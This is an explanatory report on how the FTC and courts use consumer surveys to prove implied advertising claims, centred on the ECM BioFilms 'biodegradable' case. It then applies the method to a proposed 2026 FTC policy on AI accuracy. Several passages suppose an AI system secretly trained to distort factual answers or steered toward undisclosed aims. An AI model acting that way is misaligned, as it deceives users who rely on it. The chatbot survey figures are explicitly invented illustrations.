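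Fine print does not correct a misleading impression. The FTC reasons that many people read only the headline, and in a case against the supermarket chain Giant Food it agreed that very few readers would read the small type. An accurate label doesn't excuse a misleading advertisement either, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A qualification can work if people are bound to see it, as in a contest that nobody could enter without reading the text below the headline. Fine print can be enough for a minor detail. In one case about surveys of technicians who repaired Litton's microwave ovens, the FTC accepted small type to disclose that the technicians serviced "Litton and one other brand", but not to disclose that the survey covered only agencies authorised by Litton.

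### When a survey is necessary

The FTC can often decide what an advertisement implies by reading it. Under *Kraft*, a 1992 appeals court decision, it can rely on its own reading only if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement. Otherwise it needs outside evidence of how consumers interpret the advertisement. Sayyed (2026) describes this framework in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, a response to the agency's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, and traces it back to the FTC's 1984 *Thompson Medical* decision. FTC lawyers cite the same two cases for the agency's preference for experimental surveys, although it also accepts consumer testimony, marketing research and expert opinion.

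A complaint can fail without such evidence. FTC lawyers alleged that people who bought unmarked craft goods from Leonard Porter, a seller in Alaska, would wrongly assume that native Alaskans had made them by hand. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because the lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed this, and nobody could tell whether they did just by looking at the goods.

A survey can also help establish how much proof people expect an advertiser to have for a claim. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, and its substantiation policy lists consumer surveys among the evidence for what that basis should be.

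A company that sues a competitor under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, usually has more need of a survey. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's handbook, explains that courts presume deception if an advertisement is literally false, as when a manufacturer calls itself the only maker of BPA-free bottles but another company makes them too. If the advertisement is true but misleading, such as "cholesterol free" on a product that raises cholesterol levels, the company suing generally needs a survey to prove that consumers get a false impression.

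A rare exception applies to a literally true statement that can only convey a false message. Venable's example is a competitor of ABC advertising that "No restaurant chef in New York uses an ABC mixer" when ABC doesn't make professional mixers. The only possible message is that ABC makes them and chefs have rejected them.

*Information and Decisionmaking at the Federal Trade Commission* notes that some courts seem to be moving towards the FTC's approach, which requires outside proof only when the decision maker can't confidently interpret the advertisement without it. One reason for the difference between FTC cases and competitors' lawsuits is that courts give great weight to the judgment of the FTC, which deals with deception constantly. A competitor lacks that expertise and has an obvious interest in the outcome.

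### How an implied-claim survey works

Suppose a company advertises a raincoat with a photograph of a hiker and the slogan "Made for mountain weather". A competitor complains that people will take this to mean the coat keeps out hours of heavy rain, which it doesn't.

The competitor's expert should question people who might buy a raincoat. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter in a manual for American judges, gives examples of surveys that questioned the wrong people. In a dispute about software for police departments, one survey sampled people who used photographs in law enforcement but had no influence over buying the software. People at running events would be a poor sample for a case about running shoes, since they probably know the brands better than most buyers. The opening questions should also conceal what the survey is about, for example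 by asking which kinds of clothing people plan to buy rather than whether they plan to buy this coat.

Most experts recruit from online panels, whose members volunteer for paid surveys. Such a sample can't reliably show exactly how many Americans believe something, but Diamond and colleagues consider it generally good enough for comparing two randomly assigned groups, unless the people it leaves out would react differently to the advertisement.

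A computer then randomly shows each person either the real advertisement or a *control*, which should be as similar as possible without the disputed content. Here, the control could have the same photograph and price but no slogan. A control with the slogan "Ready for wet hills" might convey the same message and hide the effect. If the control showed only the coat's name, any difference in answers might come from the photograph instead of the slogan. An expert who suspects that both the photograph and the slogan convey the message can use two controls, one without each.

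The questions should move from general to specific, because a question about rain could suggest rain to people who hadn't thought of it. The survey might begin with the open question "What did the advertisement tell you about this coat?" People answer in their own words, so few of them are repeating a suggestion, but they may leave out things they noticed. In an experiment on a different subject, which asked what is most important for children to learn, 62% of people chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 5% gave that answer without one.

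A closed question about heavy rain can then pick up what people left out. The researcher can first ask a *filter question*: "Did the advertisement say or suggest anything about how the coat performs in rain?" Only those who say yes are asked what it suggested. This reduces guessing, but it may lose people who have an opinion and say no to avoid further questions. A milder filter offers "don't know" as an answer. Diamond and colleagues describe separate filter questions as giving a conservative estimate, while a survey with no filter may count guesses as opinions.

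Someone must then sort the open answers into categories. In a lawsuit between Coca-Cola and Tropicana, an expert reported that 43% of people thought an advertisement portrayed the juice as freshly squeezed, but the judge read the answers and counted no more than 15%. Academic researchers usually guard against this by having several people code the answers without knowing the purpose of the study. In court, the other side can also read every answer and do its own count.

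Suppose that 400 people see each version of the raincoat advertisement. After the real one, 152 people (38%) say it conveyed that the coat keeps out heavy rain. After the control, 56 people (14%) say the same, perhaps because they assume that every raincoat does. The *net rate* is 38 − 14 = 24 percentage points. It comes from samples, so it needs a margin of error:

$$0.24 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{400} + \frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{400}} = 0.24 \pm 0.058$$

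The 95% interval is roughly 18 to 30 points. With 50 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval of about 7 to 41 points, which is compatible with both a small effect and a very large one.

Subtracting the control group's rate can make a large difference. In a trademark case that Diamond and colleagues cite, 51.9% of people confused two products, but so did 26.5% of those who saw the control, leaving a net rate of 25.4 percentage points.

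The net rate measures how much the disputed content increases the share of people who report the message, not the share who hold the false belief. Ruth may have thought that all raincoats keep out heavy rain before she saw either version. Her answer would then cancel out in the subtraction, even though she will still get wet if she relies on the coat in heavy rain.

### How many misled people are enough

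The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", but its Deception Statement gives no percentage. *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, cites two earlier cases that indicate roughly what percentage has been enough. In a case about Firestone tyres, the same court was unwilling to overturn the FTC's finding if an advertisement misled 15% or even 10% of buyers. In *Telebrands* (2005), the FTC found that survey results of 10.5% to 17.3% were enough to show that the advertisements communicated the disputed claims, and another appeals court upheld its decision.

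These figures are not a legal minimum. Appeals courts ask only whether the FTC had "substantial evidence", a lower standard than showing that it was probably right. A finding based on 12% could therefore survive an appeal even if the judges would have decided differently. The figures come from FTC cases, so a company suing a competitor can't assume that the same percentages would be enough.

It also matters whether a percentage is a net rate. The raincoat's 24 points, and even the 18 at the bottom of the interval, are higher than every figure from the two earlier cases. But 14% of people reported the message about the raincoat without seeing the slogan, so if a survey without a control found that 15% of people took away a message, the advertisement might have contributed almost nothing.

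### What "biodegradable" means in years

The closest precedent for asking what error rate people understand by "reliable" is the ECM BioFilms case, which depended on how soon people expect something "biodegradable" to break down. ECM sold an additive that it said would make plastic biodegrade faster. It gave manufacturers a logo with a tree and the words "ECM Biodegradable", and millions of bags, straws, bottles and other products carried this or similar wording. From 2009 or 2010, ECM also advertised that the plastic would fully biodegrade in a landfill within nine months to five years. All the experts in the case agreed that this was false, and one estimated that it would take 30 to 100 years.

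The harder question was whether the word "biodegradable" was misleading without any mention of time. ECM argued that the word describes an intrinsic property of a material and implies nothing about speed. Scientists use it in roughly this way. In one laboratory test, about 49% of the ECM plastic biodegraded over 900 days, compared with 0.1% of ordinary plastic, but the FTC cited 13 other tests that it said showed the ECM plastic did not biodegrade faster. FTC lawyers argued that consumers took the word to mean complete decomposition within a reasonably short time.

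Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, collected nearly 29,000 responses for the FTC through Google Consumer Surveys, which blocks content on a website until the visitor answers a pop-up question or pays. Each person answered one of 60 questions. Some estimated how long a plastic product would take to break down, and others did the same for a product labelled biodegradable. The table shows the share who expected the product to break down in five years or less. The last column comes from the FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Amended Supplemental Brief Responding to Issues Raised by the Commission* (2015).

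| Plastic product | Without the label | With the label | Net rate | Net rate if unclear answers are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 13% | 44–49% | 31–36 points | 49–58 points |
| Food container | 16% | 44% | 28 points | 35 points |
| Bag | 21% | 41% | 20 points | 32 points |

The last two columns differ because Frederick left out answers that didn't give a clear time. For the labelled container, 171 people gave a usable answer, and 56% of them, or about 96, said five years or less. ECM objected that leaving out the other 45 people, whose answers were unclear, biased the result, so the commissioners recalculated it as if all 45 had expected the container to take longer than five years. That lowered the figure to 96 out of 216, or 44%. Even on this unfavourable assumption, the label made a large difference. About 240 people answered each question about the bag, so its net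 rate of 20 points has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, if we treat the website visitors as a random sample.

ECM hired its own expert, David Stewart of Loyola Marymount University, who surveyed 400 people by landline. He asked how long they thought something biodegradable would take to decompose or decay. Different ways of counting the answers gave very different figures for the share who said five years or less:

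| Who did the counting, and how | Share |
|---|---|
| Stewart, as a share of all 400 people | 23% |
| The FTC's commissioners, as a share of all 400 people | 30% |
| Frederick, as a share of all 400 people | 35% |
| Frederick, as a share of the 217 people whose answers he could code | 64% |

In February 2015, an administrative law judge at the FTC ruled that the claim about nine months to five years was false, but that the agency's lawyers had not proved their case about "biodegradable" by itself. According to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *Administrative Law Judge Rejects FTC's Claim That the Term "Biodegradable" Means That* (2015), the survey results did not persuade him. In October, the commissioners reversed his ruling on the word alone. The vote was 4–0, with Maureen Ohlhausen dissenting in part (FTC, 2015). She thought the survey evidence was too flawed to prove what the average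 or typical consumer would understand, a stricter standard than what a significant minority would understand.

ECM appealed, and the Sixth Circuit sided with the FTC in 2017. The judges found that the commissioners had convincingly answered the criticisms of Frederick's survey, and added that Stewart's 23% would have been enough without it. Relying on Stewart's figure is questionable because his survey had no control. In Frederick's survey, between 13% and 21% of people expected plastic to decompose within five years even without a label. We can't subtract those percentages from Stewart's 23%, because he asked about "something" biodegradable instead of a plastic product, but some of his 23% may have been guessing or may have expected most things to decompose quickly.

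ECM also argued that people who expected decomposition within five years were being unreasonable, since nothing biodegrades that fast in a landfill. The court replied that a belief can be reasonable without being scientifically correct, and that the public's impression is what matters. It added that manufacturers had found ECM's five-year claim reasonable enough to print on their products, so ordinary shoppers could reasonably believe it too. This second argument is weaker because those manufacturers had read an express claim about five years, so their reaction is little evidence of what "biodegradable" conveys by itself.

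ECM's lawyers objected that the ruling would have absurd results. According to Emord's *FTC Bans "Biodegradable" on Products*, bananas, wood and paper would fail the five-year test, although scientists consider them all biodegradable. The FTC's order still allows ECM to call its plastic biodegradable if the company also states how long complete decomposition takes, or how fast and how far the plastic breaks down. If the plastic won't decompose where people normally throw it away, ECM must disclose where it will.

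### Vague disclaimers and changes of wording

After the FTC advised companies in 2012 not to use "biodegradable" by itself for anything that takes more than a year to decompose, ECM put an asterisk beside the word, with a note that the plastic would biodegrade in "some period greater than a year". The commissioners found this misleading too, because mentioning one year suggested that the plastic wouldn't take much longer than that. In Stewart's survey, 24% of people inferred that it would biodegrade in one year, even though the note ruled that out.

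During the case, ECM proposed a different disclaimer, saying that no scientific test could establish how quickly the product would completely biodegrade. The court agreed with the commissioners that this was too vague to correct people's beliefs, because it gave neither the rate nor the extent of decomposition. Someone who expected a bag to disappear within five years would not learn from it how much longer the bag might take.

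Frederick's other questions show how much the answers depend on wording. According to the FTC, adding the word "plastic" made a small difference, but asking "how many months" instead of "how many years" made a much larger one. The measured effect of the label also depends on the cut-off. Among people who gave a clear time for the bag, the label raised the share who expected decomposition within one year by 25 points, and the share who expected it within five years by 32. A survey about the word "reliable" could likewise get different results by asking how many chatbot answers out of 10 would be wrong than by asking how many out of 1,000.

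The two older surveys that the FTC's lawyers submitted had a more serious flaw, and the commissioners rejected both. One, by the research company Synovate, asked how many years traditional plastic takes to biodegrade, and 16% chose a time under ten years. It also asked for "a reasonable amount of time" for a biodegradable package to decompose in a landfill, and 87% chose under ten years. The lawyers treated the gap as an effect of the label, but part of it may come from asking for a prediction in the first question and a standard in the second. The other survey, by APCO, asked for the maximum time that decomposition "should" take.

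In a separate question, Frederick asked how quickly packaging must biodegrade before a company should be allowed to call it biodegradable. Of the people who gave a clear answer, 92% said five years or less. This suggests that people would object to the label on a slower product, but it doesn't show what they thought the label told them.

The FTC had a similar problem with its own rule. The National Law Review reports that the commissioners, in their written opinion, questioned the survey behind the one-year limit they had announced in 2012. They held ECM to five years instead. ECM complained that this unfairly changed the case against it, but the court found that the FTC's lawyers had mentioned both periods before, during and after the trial.

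### Common attacks on these surveys

Lawyers often accuse the other side's expert of asking leading questions. In a case about Vidal Sassoon shampoo, a commercial reported that more than 900 women had rated it higher than other brands, although each woman had tried only one shampoo. A survey asked respondents how many "different brands" from the commercial each woman had tried, with the options one, two, three, four, and five or more. About 95% chose two or more, but choosing at random would give that result 80% of the time, and the word "different" also suggests more than one.

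The best defense against this attack is a control group, because both groups answer the same question and the bias should affect both. This works only if the wording is the same. Frederick asked one group how long a plastic water bottle would take to decompose, and another how long it would take "if you saw this label" on one. The second question drew attention to the label, which a shopper might have overlooked.

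Opponents can also challenge the control. The net rate will be too low if the control conveys part of the disputed message, and may be too high if it differs from the advertisement in other ways. An expert can defend the control by explaining the reason for each difference, or by showing that two different controls give similar results. The same advertisement with a disclaimer added is a weak control, because if people overlook the disclaimer, both groups will take away the same message and the advertisement will look harmless.

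People often guess when asked about something they didn't notice. They also tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which Diamond and colleagues say has inflated yes-or-no results by about 10% across a number of studies. Offering "don't know" as an answer reduces the guessing, and subtracting the control result removes most of the rest. Subtraction can't remove guesses that the advertisement itself makes more likely. For example, a photograph of rain might lead someone to guess "waterproof" when asked about the coat, even though she hadn't concluded that before being asked.

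Critics also say that people don't look at an advertisement in a survey the way they would in a shop. This can bias the result in either direction. Someone who studies the page because she expects questions may find an implied claim she would otherwise have missed, but she may also read the fine print that corrects it. Frederick's pop-ups had the opposite problem, since people wanted to get back to a website and typically answered in about 20 seconds. Showing both groups their versions under the same conditions makes the comparison fair, even if the conditions are unrealistic. Diamond and colleagues suggest that, for products people buy online, an internet survey may be closer to everyday shopping than an interview.

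Finally, one of the parties usually pays the expert. The usual safeguards against bias are to keep respondents and interviewers from knowing who commissioned the survey, to keep lawyers out of the interviewing and analysis, and to hand over the raw answers. Lawyers may help choose the questions, since a survey expert may not know which point is in dispute. These safeguards worked reasonably well in the ECM case, where the commissioners recalculated the FTC expert's results and the company's own expert supplied some of the evidence against it.

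Courts' checks on survey evidence work less well for surveys that the court never sees. A company could test an advertisement on 50 people, dislike the result and decide not to commission a full survey. Some courts discourage this by inferring that a plaintiff who could afford a survey but didn't present one expected unfavorable results. That inference doesn't help if the company runs several small pilots and then builds its full survey around the question that gave the best result. Diamond and colleagues want experts to run pilots, which show whether people understand the questions, and to disclose them. But they acknowledge that the duty to disclose is less clear when a different expert ran the pilot and the testifying expert heard about it only through the lawyers.

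## Applying implied-claim surveys to chatbots

In a policy statement proposed on 1 July 2026, the FTC argues that AI companies have led consumers to believe that their systems try to give the best answer possible, so a company that secretly steers answers towards another goal may be deceiving its customers. The proposal cites no survey showing that consumers believe this. Researchers could survey people about this implied claim much as Shane Frederick did for "biodegradable", but they would have to adapt the method because people already hold beliefs about chatbots before they see an advertisement, and form new ones whenever they use the product.

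### What the FTC proposed

The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments on its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had requested the statement the previous December in an executive order on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal. A few news searches found no final version, but they may have missed one. Even a final version would not be binding law, because it would only explain how the FTC means to apply the existing ban on deception.

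*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the argument in three steps. First, companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to do what users ask as accurately as technology and resources allow. Second, consumers therefore reasonably expect answers free of hidden ideological goals. Third, a company that steers answers towards a goal users neither requested nor expect may be deceiving them unless it tells them it is doing so. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices".

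A disclosure in the terms of service would not be enough. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the further a disclosure departs from what consumers reasonably expect, the more prominent and persistent it has to be.

The FTC's evidence about consumers consists of marketing lines and one statistic. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a response from a technology policy think tank, reproduces several of the lines. OpenAI wrote that it was "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable". Anthropic wrote that talking to Claude should be like talking to "a brilliant friend", and elsewhere described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". xAI called its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion".

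Some of these lines are poor evidence of what ordinary users have been told. OpenAI's line comes from its article on why language models hallucinate, and is followed by a statement that hallucinations are "stubbornly hard to fully solve". Anthropic's "brilliant friend" comes from a research report on how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Few customers will have read either document. The descriptions of Grok and of Claude as "accurate" come from the companies' product websites, which more customers are likely to see.

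The claim that consumers accept AI outputs without fact-checking over 90% of the time is based on a misreading of Anthropic's study of Claude conversations. The FTC uses it to conclude that users "overwhelmingly trust" that the system is designed to serve their objectives. But even someone who skips a check because she trusts the answer may never have thought about what the system's designers wanted.

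### Wrong by accident and wrong by design

The FTC's theory of deception excludes ordinary hallucinations. If Ruth asks when a battle took place and her chatbot gives the wrong year because the model can't do better, the agency doesn't consider the mistake itself deceptive. It does see deception if the developer trained the model to give a wrong year for political reasons without saying so.

However, Arnold & Porter point out that a company could still get into trouble for misrepresenting how likely or frequent hallucinations are. If it led customers to think that its chatbot invents a fact once in a thousand answers when the real rate was one in twenty, that message would be false even though the hallucinations were accidental.

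A survey can therefore test two implied claims, that the chatbot tries to answer accurately and that it succeeds at some particular rate. Most of the argument over the proposal concerns the first, but only the second can produce a number to compare with the chatbot's measured accuracy. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other, because a chatbot could try to answer accurately and still often be wrong.

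### The dispute over consumers' expectations

Sayyed objects that the FTC has assumed the implied claim instead of establishing it. In his view, "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery. He argues that if the agency thinks people infer a specific promise from such lines, it needs surveys or similar evidence for each company and each claim. He suggests that it could first use its legal power to demand information from companies about what they tell customers and what customers expect.

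Szóka and colleagues also call for surveys, but add that encyclopedias made bolder promises than AI companies do. In 1922, for example, the *Encyclopedia Americana* advertised its accuracy, fairness, and freedom from political or religious bias.

A survey with a control group can help show whether a line is puffery. If people dismiss "truth-seeking" as a boast, those who see the word should give about the same estimates of the chatbot's accuracy as those who don't. If seeing the word raises estimates by 15 points, at least some people probably take it seriously.

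Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), raise a different objection in *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). They argue that the concept of accuracy applies to a program that diagnoses disease from labelled data, and to individual facts in a chatbot's answer. They say it doesn't apply to a general language model as a whole, or to a search engine, because most requests have no single correct response. The law firm ZwillGen similarly argues that the FTC misunderstands what "accurate" means in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

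This is a good reason not to ask people how accurate a chatbot is in general, but it does not apply to a stated set of questions with agreed answers, such as 100 questions about voter registration deadlines. Sayyed makes almost the same distinction, accepting accuracy as a benchmark for factual queries but not for marriage advice or a persuasive essay. The survey therefore has to ask about particular kinds of question and leave out those for which nobody could write an answer key.

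The FTC's inference is still reasonable for simple factual questions. No survey is needed to establish that a shop selling a thermometer implies that the thermometer is meant to show the temperature. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline wants the real date, and a company that offers a chatbot for such questions arguably implies that the chatbot will try to give it. The FTC says consumers expect these systems to strive for accuracy, so a warning about mistakes doesn't contradict the implied claim. For the same reason, the FTC's acknowledgment that the systems only "strive for" complete accuracy doesn't make the inference harder to draw, though Sayyed thinks it does.

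Users would also find hidden steering difficult to detect. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people rely on AI for financial, legal and medical matters, which makes its integrity a consumer protection issue. Szóka and colleagues reply that people can easily put the same question to several chatbots. By doing this, Ruth could learn that two answers differ, but not which one is right, and she would learn nothing if both companies steered their answers the same way.

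The inference becomes weaker when a chatbot has several aims. The FTC accepts that AI systems often pursue more than one objective and that consumers often expect this. It also exempts some refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed asks how anyone can tell which undisclosed objectives violate people's expectations. The thermometer argument can't help here, because users may accept a chatbot softening bad news but not changing a date. A survey could at least show which kinds of changes most users accept.

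Companies also market their chatbots differently. Public Knowledge and its co-authors point out that "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered" are different promises from "safe, accurate, and secure". A survey about one company's page would therefore be weak evidence of what another company's customers believe.

### Cases where the company stated the claim

The FTC has an easier task when a company makes a specific claim. In 2025 it settled a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, although independent testing on general-purpose text had found it was 53% accurate. The agency could compare the two figures without surveying consumers about what the claim meant.

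Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF list other FTC cases over claims about what AI products could do. These involved DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, IntelliVision's claims about its facial recognition software, and Evolv's claims about its weapons screening. The groups want the FTC to withdraw its new proposal, but they describe these earlier cases as proper consumer protection.

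None of the lines quoted from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contains a number, so comparing "accurate" with a test result requires knowing what rate of correct answers people take the word to mean. A chatbot that gets 80 out of 100 answers right is better than advertised if most people think "accurate" means 75, but well below what was advertised if they think it means 98.

The First Amendment poses another problem, because it limits the government's power to regulate speech. It protects an encyclopedia's contents more than an advertisement for the encyclopedia. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC can't police promises of accuracy without deciding what is true. They cite the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, who in 2004 declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself.

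A case they cite suggests a way to separate the two. The FTC sued Agora Financial over a book that claimed to show how to reverse diabetes. A federal court declined to judge the book's medical theory, but found two false statements in the advertising. One said the method had nothing to do with changing your diet, although part of it was about diet. The other said the method had been scientifically proven to work in 28 days, although no one had tested it. Checking a message about how many registration deadlines a chatbot gets right is closer to checking those advertising statements than to judging whether Fox News is balanced. Checking whether a chatbot's account of history is "ideological" is much closer to the Fox News case.

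### An illustrative survey

The following design is an illustration, and its results are invented. It tests a chatbot's product page, which calls the chatbot "accurate" and shows a sample conversation about a medicine's side effects.

Researchers would recruit 3,000 adults who have not used this chatbot but might do so in the next six months, and randomly show each person one of three pages:

| Page | What people see | What it measures |
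|---|---|---|
| Real page | The company's page as a new customer would see it | Expectations after the advertising |
| Control page | The same name, price, layout and list of functions, without the word "accurate" or the sample conversation | Expectations people report without the disputed content |
| Warning page | The real page, with a large box above the sign-up button: "About one in four answers on voting rules and medicines is wrong" | Whether a specific warning changes expectations |

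The control keeps the list of functions because any chatbot's page would have one. It leaves out both the adjective and the sample conversation, because a fluent, correct answer about a medicine could suggest reliability on its own.

The warning includes a number because vague disclaimers tend not to correct specific beliefs, and ECM's did not. The researchers could add a fourth group that sees only "AI can make mistakes". The number in the warning has to come from a real test of the chatbot, or the survey would mislead people.

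Researchers would first ask an open question: "What, if anything, did this page tell you about the chatbot?" They would then ask a filter question, "Did the page say or suggest anything about how often its answers are correct?", and those who said yes would describe what it suggested. The researchers would mention numbers only after these questions. For each of several kinds of question, they would show three examples and ask: "Out of 100 questions of this kind, how many would it answer correctly?" People would also say how many it would get wrong and how many it would decline to answer, so that the three numbers add up to 100, or they could choose "don't know".

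The early questions measure the message people took from the page, and the later ones measure what they believe. Ruth may say the page suggested the chatbot is almost never wrong but still expect 80 correct answers out of 100, because she doesn't believe advertisements. The survey should record both, since an advertisement could convey a false claim to many people and convince only a few of them.

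Half the participants should estimate the number of wrong answers first. Frederick's results changed considerably when he asked about months instead of years, and the word "wrong" might have a similar effect. If one version gives an average of 85 correct answers and the other 75, the researchers should report both.

To test the FTC's own claim, researchers could ask participants what the chatbot is designed to do when someone asks a factual question. They could then ask whether participants would be surprised by each of several hidden aims, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon, softening bad news, favouring an advertiser's products, or changing a historical fact to suit the developer's politics. Sayyed complains that the FTC's examples of ideological steering all run in one political direction, so half the participants should read about a left-wing distortion and the other half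 about a right-wing one.

The researchers would also need to know whether the expectations matter to customers. The FTC would probably presume that a claim about the accuracy of a chatbot sold for answering questions is material, but a claim about the chatbot's aims is less certain to qualify. The survey could end by telling people the chatbot's measured accuracy, or describing one of the hidden aims, and asking whether they would still sign up. People don't always do what they say they would, so if the company cooperated, it would be better to measure how many people actually sign up after seeing the real and warning pages.

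In the same week, the researchers would put several hundred questions of each kind to the chatbot, using the settings a new customer gets.

The FTC's proposal cites no survey like this, and Szóka and colleagues ask for evidence of the kind without citing any either.

### Gross rates and net rates

Suppose the survey and the accuracy test gave these results. The middle columns show the share of people who expected at least 90 correct answers out of 100:

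| Kind of question | Correct in the test | Real page | Control page | Warning page | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 97 out of 100 | 71% | 66% | 58% | 5 points |
| Side effects of medicines | 80 out of 100 | 52% | 33% | 30% | 19 points |
| Voting rules | 70 out of 100 | 46% | 38% | 21% | 8 points |

The *gross rate* is the share of people who held the expectation after seeing the real page. The *net rate* is the gross rate minus the share who held it after seeing the control. With 1,000 people in each group, each net rate has a margin of error of about 4 points.

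The questions about voting show why the survey should report both the percentage who held a belief after seeing the real page and the difference from the control. After seeing the real page, 46% of people expected at least 90 correct answers, so nearly half overestimated the chatbot by 20 points or more. But 38% expected the same after seeing the control. The page's claims account for only 8 points, which is less than the 10.5% at the lower end of the range in the *Telebrands* case. The company could fairly argue that its page did little to create the false belief, but it would be badly wrong to claim that few customers misunderstand the product.

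For medicines, 52% of people overestimated the chatbot by at least 10 points, and the page accounted for 19 of those 52 percentage points. This would be much better evidence against the company, and the sample conversation would be the likely cause. For well-known facts, the gross rate is the highest in the table, but the people who expected at least 90 correct answers were right.

The same split applies to average belief error. Let $\bar{B}_R$ be the average estimate after the real page, $\bar{B}_C$ the average after the control page, and $A$ the measured accuracy:

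$$\underbrace{\bar{B}_R - A}_{\text{gross belief error}} = \underbrace{(\bar{B}_R - \bar{B}_C)}_{\text{added by the page's claims}} + \underbrace{(\bar{B}_C - A)}_{\text{present without them}}$$

If people expected an average of 84 correct answers about voting rules after seeing the real page and 81 after seeing the control, their gross belief error would be +14 points. The page's claims would account for 3 of those points, and the other 11 would be there without them.

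Subtracting the control is right for deciding what to blame on an advertisement, since the advertiser isn't responsible for beliefs that customers already held. But a researcher who wants to know what users expect from a chatbot shouldn't subtract anything, because users act on everything they believe about it, whether they got it from the product page or from a relative.

The two rates also need different samples. An online panel is usually good enough for a net rate, but the gross rate is an estimate for a whole population, so the sample has to resemble that population. If panel members use and trust technology more than other people do, the gross rate will be too high even if the net rate is about right. To estimate the gross rate, researchers should therefore recruit people at random, for example by writing to randomly selected addresses.

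A gross rate also includes guesses, many of which the control would have removed. Some people will say 90 because it is a round number. Paying a bonus for estimates close to the measured accuracy would encourage people to think harder.

The net rate can miss the effect of the company's earlier advertising, which the control group may also have seen. If the company has promoted its chatbot as reliable for three years, that campaign will have raised expectations in every group, so the subtraction removes its effect. To measure the effect of the company's reputation, the researchers could show some people the control page with an invented brand name. If people expected 72 correct answers about voting from the invented brand and 81 from the real one, reputation would account for the difference of 9. The researchers still couldn't attribute all 9 to advertising, since news coverage and friends'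 recommendations also affect reputation.

The warning's effect is just as easy to misjudge. In the example, it cut the share expecting at least 90 correct answers about voting from 46% to 21%. But it also lowered expectations about well-known facts, where high expectations were justified. A company that put a frightening warning on everything might reduce overestimation on one subject and create underestimation on another, and a survey covering only voting would not detect the underestimation.

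A company could publish such a warning voluntarily. If the government required it, the wording would matter legally. Szóka and colleagues and the Public Knowledge group both argue that the First Amendment allows compelled commercial disclosures only if they are factual and uncontroversial. An error rate on a published set of questions seems closer to meeting that standard than a statement that the company has put ideology before accuracy. However, the Public Knowledge group warns that many current AI benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, and considers benchmarks more useful for now in supporting claims that companies already choose to make.

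### After people use the chatbot

A chatbot produces new text every time somebody uses it, and the way it writes may persuade the user that it is reliable. A bottle's owner, in contrast, doesn't learn how fast it will biodegrade by using it. Many people will also start using a chatbot in an app or at work without seeing the product page. A survey that covers only that page could find a net rate near zero and miss the main source of people's belief that the chatbot is reliable.

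The researchers could recruit further groups, show them the real page, and have them use the chatbot for half an hour before giving their estimates. Each person would ask 20 factual questions from a prepared list. Half would see the chatbot's usual answers. As a control, the other half would see the same answers cut down to a statement of the fact, with no explanation or friendly opening. The two versions would be right and wrong on the same questions, so a difference between the groups' estimates would come from the manner and length of the answers.

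Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The comparison would show whether that extra confidence also affects what people expect from the chatbot in future.

Estimates may rise after use because people have learned that the chatbot is good, so a rise alone does not show deception. Suppose Ruth expects 80 correct answers out of 100 before the session, with a prior strength of 10, and the chatbot then gets 14 of her 20 questions right. If she noticed every error, the Beta–Bernoulli rule would lower her estimate to (8 + 14)/30, or about 73 out of 100. If she says 88, she has probably missed some errors. If people who read plain versions of the same answers say 80 on average and those who read the usual versions say 88, the manner of the answers added 8 points.

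The researchers should question these people again after four weeks of using the chatbot at home. By then they may have forgotten the page, caught some mistakes, or got used to relying on answers they never checked. As in a longer panel, the researchers should keep people who stop using the chatbot in the study, repeat the accuracy test, and question another group for the first time at four weeks. With permission, the researchers could also score the accuracy of a sample of the answers each person received at home, since someone who asks mostly easy questions, such as the names of capital cities, has good reason to become more confident.

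It is less clear whether the law would treat a chatbot's manner as a claim by the company. The FTC's Deception Statement lets the agency consider an entire "transaction, or course of dealing" as well as the advertisement. Public Knowledge and its co-authors explain that developers set a model's core personality and way of answering in a later stage of training, so the company does choose the manner. But both this group and Szóka and colleagues regard such choices as protected speech, and would probably object to a rule about tone even if it didn't require anyone to judge whether the answers were true.

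The result would be useful to the company even if it were never used in court. If most of the overestimation came from the product page, rewriting the page could remove it. If most of it came from conversations with the chatbot, users would go on expecting too much whatever the website said. The company would then have to put a warning beside the chatbot's answers on subjects where it often fails.

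## Turning measured beliefs into a standard

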